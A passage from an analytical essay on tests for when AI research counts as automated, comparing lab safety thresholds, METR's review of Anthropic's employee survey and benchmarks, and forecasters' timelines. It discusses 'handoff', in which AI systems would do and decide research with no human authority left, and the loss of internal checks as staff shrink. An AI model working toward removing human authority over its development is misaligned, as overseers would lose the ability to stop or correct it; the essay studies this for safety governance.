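| METR's model, 99% of tasks automated | 100 | 100% | 85 |
| Tadepalli's model, 95% of tasks automated | 10 | 100% | 5 |
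| Scarce chips, half of the labour from AI | 50 | 1% | 0 |

The invented company needs at most a tenth of its staff in year 1 but three quarters in year 3. A forecaster using the small-staff criterion would therefore call the company more automated in year 1, while one using the dismissal test would choose year 3.

In METR's model, a company that has automated 99% of its tasks still needs 85 people, because the tasks left to them limit the speed of everything else. Automating 99.9% of the tasks would make research faster, but the company would still need 85 people. If *α* were 0.1, it would need 60.

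Cotra's picture of people giving broad goals to teams of AI agents suggests another way to estimate the number. Suppose a company runs 100 teams of agents, each team takes a month to finish a goal, and one person can choose 50 goals a year and judge the results. The company needs 1,200 goals a year, so 24 people are enough. If the agents finish each goal in four days instead, the company needs more than 9,000 goals a year and about 180 people. Faster AI could therefore increase the number of people a company needs, unless each goal also became broader or AI took over some of the choosing.

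Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that sessions of its model Claude already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. An idle session doesn't leave chips idle if other sessions can use them, so the company isn't losing 80% of its speed. But if the AI still needed as much human input, dismissing nine tenths of the staff would make the waits much longer.

A company would try to keep its best researchers. If chips limit the number of experiments, and these researchers choose much better experiments than the rest, a small group of them might achieve more than the full staff did. They would need enough time to consider every choice, and AI could help by preparing the options and discarding the obviously bad ones. The small-staff criterion should therefore specify whether the company may pick who stays, because a company that could run well with its ten best researchers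 might do badly with ten average ones.

People may also stay for reasons other than speed. Pistillo and colleagues divide the decisions people still make into *direction-setting*, which means choosing research questions and experiments, and *authorization*, which means approving steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a model release. In one recent Anthropic project they describe, AI agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction. That person might have made a large difference to the project's speed. Someone who only authorizes steps may slow research down, and would be the first person removed if speed were all that mattered.

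Pistillo and colleagues call the transfer of all this work to AI "handoff". They consider it complete only when AI systems have the ability and authority to do the research, review it and make the decisions, with no human involvement. Handoff would be incomplete if one executive still had the power to stop a training run, even if the company could dismiss everyone else and speed up. Handoff therefore can't be defined as a condition on *V* alone, because it also depends on who is allowed to decide.

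A company can approach the small-staff criterion gradually, unlike the dismissal test. It could move a tenth of its researchers to other work, check whether progress slowed, and bring them back if it did. Chan and colleagues include the number of researchers among the metrics that companies could track fairly easily and that outsiders could estimate from public sources. If a company halved its research staff and kept its pace with the same chips and no extra outside help, this would show that half the staff had been enough, but not how the company would do with no research staff, because in some of the models above nearly all of the loss comes when the last person leaves.

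Chan and colleagues also warn that with far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities, with few checks from inside or outside the company. These people might also be harder to overrule. At the company where any ten researchers are enough, a single resignation among the original 100 would not slow research, but once only ten remain, each resignation would slow it by a tenth.

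## What companies' thresholds ask and what has been observed

AI companies have set in advance how much automation of their research would require extra precautions. Some of their thresholds concern AI that could replace the staff, as in the dismissal test. Others concern faster progress while the staff are still working, and a company could cross one of those even if its research would stop without the staff.

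### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The company worries about fast progress in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now it assesses only AI research, where its models are probably strongest. It will consider the threshold crossed if it finds either of the following:

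- **Substitution:** its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- **Doubling:** AI capabilities are improving at twice their earlier rate, or Anthropic expects them to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic plans to have several precautions in place by then. For example, it wants to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and for misbehaviour by people or models.

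The substitution condition is close to a dismissal test that tolerates no slowdown, but its wording doesn't specify which output the AI must match. Anthropic's researchers now produce much of their output with Claude's help. If AI alone has to match that output, the condition is *V(0, a) ≥ V(h, a)*. If it only has to match what the same people could do unaided, the condition is roughly parity, as with the Automated Coder.

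The cost limit also makes the condition easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute for experiments and $1 billion on its research staff, and AI systems can do the staff's work equally well for $5 billion. The company meets the condition, but if the AI systems run on chips taken from experiments, only half the compute for experiments remains. If progress grows with the square root of that compute, dismissing the staff slows research by 29%, and the company fails Cotra's test.

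The doubling condition differs from both tests because it compares the company's present speed, with people and AI together, to its past speed, and so doesn't use *V(0, a)*. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the condition refers to the progress of AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Progress may not double when productivity does, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

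Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. Anthropic's example is a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must grow 27-fold, which would take three years at the old rate. In METR's model with an *α* of 0.3, algorithmic progress becomes three times as fast once AI can do about 97% of research tasks, and people are still essential at that point.

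OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out similar thresholds in 2025. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Threshold | What would cross it | Kind of condition | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers | Replacing the whole staff | Dismissal or parity |
| Anthropic, doubling | Capabilities improve twice as fast, largely because of AI | Acceleration | Neither |
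| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would | Assistance | Neither |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An AI agent surpasses human research scientists | Autonomy | Dismissal |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (alternative) | A new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Acceleration | Neither |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any team of AI researchers at a similar cost | Replacing a team | Dismissal of one team |
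| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Acceleration | Neither |

OpenAI's two levels, an assistant for every researcher and a fivefold speed-up, are far apart. If giving every researcher an assistant doubles the company's labour, progress speeds up by only 23% when *α* is 0.3. In METR's model, a fivefold speed-up would require AI to do about 99.5% of the tasks. Google DeepMind's automation threshold resembles a trial that removes a single team, so it is easier to meet than a threshold that requires dismissing everyone.

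No threshold in the table concerns staff who stay and add nothing. A company that had properly established that its staff added nothing would also have met Anthropic's substitution condition, provided its AI was cheap enough.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a lower bar for replacement, which was AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of that bar. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

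By then most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

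Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) pointed out in its original review that Anthropic had therefore counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR dropped the complaint from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its public report.

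METR also objected that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. The survey included a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", a phrase that might have suggested the desired answer. METR doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because its earlier trials with software developers had shown that this is hard. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and an option for probabilities below 1%.

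METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a scientific field.

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then be much faster even though the AI couldn't replace the staff. The survey would not have detected this, because its question was about replacing a junior researcher.

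A firm "no" to that question would still be good evidence that a company can't dismiss everyone, because AI would have to replace the junior researchers too. A "yes" would be weaker evidence that it can. Junior staff mostly carry out tasks that others specify, and AI that replaced all the junior staff might still need senior staff to specify the tasks.

### Problems the staff had already solved

Anthropic used another measure, a benchmark called CoBench, in its next risk report, which assessed its models as of 15 July. As the commentator Mowshowitz describes it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a model has to find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's staff had run into and solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model of the spring, could already diagnose reliably. It thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for the research staff.

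Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. Since the successor did worse, differences of a few points probably don't mean much. The scores also don't measure the share of research problems that AI can solve, because Anthropic removed many of the easy ones.

CoBench is closer to the dismissal test than the survey was, because its problems come from the staff's own work. But in every case a person had already noticed that something was wrong and decided it was worth fixing. If the staff were dismissed, the AI systems would have to do that too. A model that scored 85% would also leave 15% of the problems undiagnosed, so the effect of dismissing the staff would depend on how much damage those problems did.

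Anthropic concluded in August that its models couldn't replace its researchers, especially the senior ones. But according to Mowshowitz, many of the company's engineers had begun to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months.

The company has kept to this conclusion in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. In September it described Claude Fable 5.1 as "well below the capability" of the same staff. Neither phrase implies that research would stop without people. A company that would lose half its research speed by dismissing these staff could write the same, even though it would have passed adequacy long before.

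### Has progress already doubled?

Anthropic also said in the August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because, according to a news item on Webull, its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

METR then examined the question from inside Anthropic, where the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked for eleven weeks until 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. The table gives these estimates, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its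 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

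METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the central estimate, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9 times the old rate. AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

It is hard to tell whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold, because the company compares progress with its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly. If AI was already speeding up research by 10% during METR's earlier period, the figure of 1.9 should be about 2.1. If the fastest sustained stretch was 10% faster than METR's average for the period, it should be about 1.7.

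METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Less than a week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, and again judged that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objected to this judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate.

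The evidence is about evenly balanced on whether a doubling has already happened, but Anthropic's policy also covers a doubling that the company expects. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which favours Mowshowitz's reading. Outsiders can't check this thoroughly because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers.

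METR's estimate helps compare the criteria. If AI has made Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it was with the tools of 2024 and 2025, parity with those tools allows a slowdown of up to 42%, which is an easier standard than Cotra's 25%. If the lower estimate of 1.4 is right and AI again accounts for 80% of the increase, parity allows only about 24%, and the two criteria nearly coincide. METR didn't estimate how much Anthropic would slow down if it dismissed its staff.

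### More code than progress

Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figures include scripts and experimental code.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March, the company asked 130 members of its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

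Lines of code have thus increased eightfold, output has increased fourfold by the staff's own estimate, and the pace of progress has about doubled by METR's estimate. The figures cover different months and use different baselines, but one would expect the increase to shrink from each measure to the next. If coding takes a quarter of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job becomes only 28% faster. Researchers who produce four times as much also still share the same chips, and with an *α* of 0.3, four times as much labour speeds up progress by about 50%.

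The 80% is also not the automated share, *f*. An engineer who describes a feature, rejects Claude's first version and approves the second has written none of the merged lines. In METR's model, describing the feature and judging the result would still count as human tasks. If she left, the company might also lose the code Claude writes under her direction.

At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code. The company introduced an automated reviewer and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website. Mowshowitz inferred from Anthropic's description of its safeguards that by August people no longer did most of the code reviews. A few months earlier, removing the human reviewers would have delayed almost all the work.

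Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still producing correct results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't translate into faster training of real models. But if this were a team's whole job, people would probably add nothing to it, and the team could pass both tests.

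### Choosing what to work on

Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Its project on AI supervision shows how far AI can get when people choose only the problem and agents design every experiment. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored solutions from 0%, where the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

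This is good evidence for adequacy on one problem, because the agents made progress without anybody directing their experiments. It is weaker evidence that a company could dismiss its researchers. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Staff still have to make judgments such as whether a method is worth trying at full size.

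Anthropic has also tried to compare its models' judgment with its researchers'. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, gave models the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another model, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5's choice was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

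Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly in a fifth of all decisions, a model with these success rates would win 29% of the comparisons. It would win more than half only if they chose badly in over two thirds of decisions. The results suggest that researchers could benefit from a second opinion if they could tell when to accept it, but they don't show that research would go better if the AI chose every step.

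People's knowledge also affects how much they get out of the AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more the person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Most of these people were not AI researchers, and experts may also bring tasks that suit Claude better. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what the zero-contribution test requires, which is that it make no difference who gives the instructions.

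### Months of software, days of research

Greenblatt's trials from early 2026 show the same contrast within one person's experiments. On the Redwood Research blog, he describes giving AI agents two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance about goals, measurements and infrastructure, then left the agents mostly alone. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects. In one, their program nearly matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features.

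He also gave the agents the hard AI research task of improving something that people had already optimised well. They made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. The agents were poor at finding good ideas, deciding which to investigate and dividing their time between them. They spent most of their effort on small adjustments and much of the rest waiting for experiments to finish.

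The software results were therefore between ten and eighty times as large as the research result, measured in human working time. Part of this difference arose because the research task left little room for improvement. But Greenblatt saw the same weakness in smaller AI safety projects, where the agents could do relatively straightforward tasks that would take a person a day to a few weeks. Their poor judgment was the biggest obstacle, and he often compensated by having them work far more thoroughly than a person would need to.

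Greenblatt expected large gains from 15 minutes of human tips a day because the agents often made mistakes obvious even to someone who knew little about the project. Such advice becomes more valuable as the agents improve. Suppose they do as much work in a day as 20 people, but a quarter of it goes into directions that a person could quickly see were pointless. If 15 minutes of advice redirects that quarter, it saves five days of human work. If the agents did only as much as one person, the same advice would save two hours.

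AI did nearly everything on this project by task count, but without the adviser the project would lose a quarter of its useful work, which is just enough to fail Cotra's test. The research is highly automated and the marginal product of human labour is high, as in METR's model. The adviser might add less in practice, because Greenblatt found that the agents weren't especially good at using advice.

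In his software projects, the agents worked almost alone after the first couple of hours and did well, which is close to dismissing human staff on a small scale. The research task gives some support for adequacy, but suggests that a company relying on such agents for its ideas would have been very slow. His view of the daily tips is relevant to the zero-contribution test, but it is only an expectation.

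These results are also old for this field. Greenblatt used public models from early 2026, and by the autumn Opus 5 had matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, in a November METR update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Repeating Greenblatt's projects with current models, once with the daily tips and once without, would be a fairly inexpensive way to measure how much the tips still help. Some of the projects would need to have results that are hard to check, because that is where he found the agents' judgment weakest.

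## How the choice of test changes forecast dates

In the same post on the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt gave a 30% chance that an AI company will reach parity by the end of 2028, and about a 26% chance that one will reach full automation by then, meaning that firing everyone would slow its research by only about 5%. A company that can do without its staff that easily has almost certainly reached parity too, so the four-point difference is roughly the probability that AI companies will have reached parity but not full automation by that date. Greenblatt evidently expects the two milestones to come close together. If a company reaches parity by the end of 2028, his figures imply an 87% chance (26 ÷ 30) that one will have reached full automation as well.

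The four-point difference between Greenblatt's probabilities for parity and full automation corresponds to about five months. His median for parity is early 2031, so his probability for parity rises from 30% to 50% in a little over two years, or about nine points a year. If his probability for full automation rises at a similar rate, it reaches 30% in the spring of 2029. The five-month estimate applies only to futures in which AI improves quickly, and the gap may be longer in others.

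Greenblatt's own estimate has changed by much more than four points. At the beginning of 2025, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he gave about a 25% chance of AI capable of full automation by the start of 2029. He later lowered this to around 15%, then raised it to 26% because of the coding agents of early 2026. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's April update, a forecaster who appears to be Greenblatt gave a 25% chance of full automation by the middle of 2028, then wrote that on reflection he expected it slightly later. His post gives 26% by the end of that year. This reconsideration moved the date by about as much as changing the test from parity to full automation.

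### Cotra's dates

In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. With less than a month left, this looks very unlikely. On Planned Obsolescence, she also gave a 5% chance of AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field, and 2.5% for self-sufficient AI. She thought the 5% outcome would mainly come about if a company automated its research in mid-2026 and then improved its AI very rapidly. Her forecasts therefore imply at most about even odds that a company passing the dismissal test in 2026 would also have AI that outperforms the best experts by the end of the year.

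Her later post on Planned Obsolescence covers adequacy, parity and supremacy. She wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy, and she expected it within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy would follow within a year after that. Greenblatt reports her median for parity as early 2030. The same beliefs could therefore put automated AI research two, four or five years away, depending on the milestone.

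None of these forecasts is for the zero-contribution test. In Cotra's account, AI would meet that test shortly before supremacy, when the staff no longer contribute anything but are not yet a hindrance. It would meet her own dismissal test a little after parity, so the two dates would be less than a year apart. She expects a short gap because a company at parity would have the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would improve the AI very quickly. A forecaster who expects slower improvement after parity should expect a longer gap.

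### When different people use different words

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives much higher probabilities than Greenblatt. He sees about a 60% chance that a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without people by the end of 2028. If pressed for a figure for 2027, he would say 30%.

The difference between Clark's 60% and Greenblatt's 26% comes partly from real disagreement and partly from wording. Clark sets no minimum speed. He argues that most progress comes from enlarging existing systems, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and that even uncreative AI could do this, though more slowly than AI with original ideas. A model that trained a slightly better successor in three years would seem to satisfy his description. It would meet the adequacy criterion but fall far short of passing any dismissal test.

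Clark also expects a small-scale demonstration sooner, within a year or two, because the most advanced models cost much more and take many people to build. A headline that an AI had trained its successor could therefore be about a model far behind the best ones.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed most during 2026. At the start of the year, the median forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of its forecasters, were late 2029 and early 2032 for the Automated Coder. In April, the project moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, largely because AI agents were completing longer coding tasks than the two had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

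Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In April, Lifland had not expected AI that could match a company's coders until 2030. By November, he expected AI that could match the best researchers about three years before that date.

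The November forecast depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR's central estimate implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in 2025. METR's lower figure for the overall pace is a 1.3-fold increase. If AI again accounted for 80% of the increase, it would have sped up progress by only 24%.

The table shows the forecasts in the order people made them, including the one from Kwa's model.

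| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Criterion | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | Dismissal at 25% | 10% by end of 2026 |
| Kwa's model | February 2026 | 99% of research tasks automated | Median in 2032 |
| Cotra | By spring 2026 | Parity | Median early 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Parity | 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Dismissal at 5% | About 26% by end of 2028 |
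| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Clark | May 2026 | A leading model can train its successor alone | 30% for 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The older forecasts may well be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Most of the difference between Greenblatt's spring forecast for parity and the November forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher probably reflects seven months of news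 rather than the different definitions.

### Why medians cannot be subtracted

Greenblatt's median date for expert-level AI, which would match the best human specialists in almost any intellectual work, is about three and a half years later than his median date for parity. But his median estimate of the time between the two events is only about 1.75 years.

The two figures are consistent. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks parity is equally likely to arrive in 3, 5 or 12 years, and that expert-level AI is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 6 years later. If the two waits are independent, the total wait has nine equally likely values.

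| Years until parity | Expert-level AI 1 year later | 2 years later | 6 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 12 | 13 | 14 | 18 |

The median wait for parity is 5 years and the median wait from parity to expert-level AI is 2 years, which add up to 7. But the median of the nine possible totals is 9 years, because the total is 7 years or less only when neither wait takes its longest value, which happens in four of the nine cases. Subtracting the median wait for parity from the median total gives a gap of 4 years, twice the forecaster's actual median gap.

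The effect occurs because both waits could be far longer than expected but can't be shorter than zero. Greenblatt gives another reason why his own figures differ. His 1.75 years covers only futures in which parity arrives before 2035, and he thinks that when parity comes early, later progress is likely to be fast too. Leaving out the late arrivals therefore removes many of the longest gaps.

Cotra's median for supremacy could be later than early 2031 even if her median for parity is early 2030 and she expects supremacy within a year of parity.

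Averages don't have this problem. In the example, the average wait for parity is 6⅔ years and the average wait after it is 3, which add up to the average total of 9⅔. But averages are of little use for events that might never happen. In Cotra and Lee's discussion of self-sufficient AI, Lee gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives, so he has a median date but no average one. To find out how far apart someone thinks two milestones are, it is better to ask for the interval directly, or for the probability of each by the same date, as Greenblatt did for 2028.

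### Stricter thresholds and the last few per cent

When progress is exponential, a much stricter threshold may add only a few months. The August update from the AI Futures Project gives a simple method for dating the Automated Coder. It starts with the factor by which AI currently speeds up a company's coders, subtracts 1 to get the part due to AI, and assumes this part doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up at present, a doubling time of five months, and a 20-fold speed-up when the milestone arrives. The part due to AI therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

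The table shows how the wait varies with the threshold and the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, though the employees may have overestimated how much AI helps them.

| Speed-up required | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 15 months | 21 months |
| 32-fold | 17 months | 25 months |
| 100-fold | 23 months | 33 months |

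Raising the requirement from 20-fold to 100-fold delays the forecast date by 8 to 12 months. Shortening the doubling time from five months to three and a half brings the date forward by 6 to 10 months, so a disagreement about doubling time can easily change the forecast as much as a different definition would.

This method can't give a date for a dismissal test, because coders could be 100 times as fast with AI and still be essential.

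Kwa's model for METR instead tracks how much of the work people still have to do. In the model, the automated share, *f*, follows an S-shaped curve. It rises quickly around 50% and then more and more slowly, approaching 100% without reaching it. What grows steadily is the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks, *f ÷ (1 − f)*. At 90% this ratio is 9, and at 99% it is 99, so moving from one to the other multiplies it by 11. The effective compute this takes depends on a parameter *v*, the speed at which better AI turns into more automation:

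*increase in effective compute = 11^(1/v).*

Kwa puts *1/v* between 1.5 and 4.2, so moving from 90% to 99% requires a 36-fold to 24,000-fold increase in effective compute. He starts by assuming that algorithms become five times as efficient each year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, the move would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

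| Rise in the automated share | Increase in effective compute | Time at 13-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 27 to 10,000 times | 1.3 to 3.6 years |
| 90% to 99% | 36 to 24,000 times | 1.4 to 3.9 years |
| 99% to 99.9% | 32 to 16,000 times | 1.4 to 3.8 years |

Each further nine of automation, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as long as the last. Suppose AI could do 40% of research tasks in January 2026, which is within Kwa's range, and *1/v* is 2.85, the middle of his range. At constant growth, AI would then reach 90% in late 2028, 99% in mid-2031 and 99.9% in early 2034. A forecaster who said "nearly all AI research" without giving a percentage could mean any of these dates.

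Growth isn't constant in the model itself, because automation speeds up the improvement of algorithms and the growth of computing power slows after 2029. If each year computing power only doubled while algorithms still improved fivefold, moving from 90% to 99% would take 1.6 to 4.4 years. The model includes both effects, and its median date for reaching 99% is 2032.

This model gives no date for the strict dismissal test, because people remain essential at any automated share below 100%. In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035, but the company would still fail even the adequacy criterion.

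Kwa doesn't seem to take the "never" literally. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. The model therefore helps estimate when AI will do almost everything, but not when a company could dismiss its staff.

Other assumptions affect forecast dates just as much. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's original model, changing one parameter could move the date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete is easier than the one before. His own model leaves it out, and its date depends mostly on *v* and on how quickly better algorithms become harder to find.

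### An old survey with two answers

Wording can also change a forecast even when two questions seem to describe the same future. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that used two definitions of human-level AI. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The forecast date for every job should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it is 69 years later (2116 versus 2047). Perhaps respondents thought of a job as more than its tasks, or pictured employers actually replacing people, which would take longer than building the machines.

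Both predictions are badly out of date, but the gap between them matters for AI research because forecasters could be asked either when AI will be able to do every research task or when it will be able to replace AI researchers. Judging by the survey, the second wording might produce much later answers. Forecasters might also consider redundancies, lawsuits and reluctant managers when asked about dismissing staff, but not when asked about staff who add nothing.

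Survey respondents also gave very different answers when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year that matched a given probability. Someone who gives a 30% chance by 2028 should also name 2028 as the year when the chance reaches 30%. Since respondents weren't consistent, Clark's and Greenblatt's probabilities for the end of 2028 are easier to compare with each other than with anyone's median year.

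### Could be dismissed, or has been

Almost all the forecasts in this section are about what AI will be able to do. A company could satisfy Greenblatt's definition of full automation in 2028 and still employ all its researchers in 2032.

People disagree about how long the delay would be between human staff adding nothing and all of them being dismissed. Some expect it to be about a day at an AI company, because AI would already be doing nearly all the work by then. Others expect it to be closer to a decade, because firms usually cut jobs as people retire or leave, and the managers who would have to decide on redundancies don't want to lose their own jobs. The legal work in buying a house, for example, consists mostly of checking identities, reading documents and updating records. AI could do much of this, but solicitors' offices still have staff.

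People who expect a short delay are probably right that AI will take over the work quickly, but wrong that the staff will be dismissed as quickly. An AI company has a strong incentive to hand a task to AI as soon as AI does it better, and its engineers are already used to delegating. But the company doesn't have to dismiss the engineers at the same time. Employment law might require it to give them notice, although it could tell them to stop work while still paying them.

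The delay has a large effect on probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 26% chance that a company will be able to dismiss all its human staff by the end of 2028, and a 15% chance that one will be able to by the end of 2027. Suppose also that any company would wait at least a year before doing so, and that only one in five would ever do it. The forecaster should then give at most a 3% chance (a fifth of 15%) that a company will have dismissed all its human staff by the end of 2028.

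A company could also dismiss its researchers before its AI was ready, because it ran out of money or believed its own claims about the AI. It would pass the test only if research then continued fast enough. An actual dismissal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for passing.

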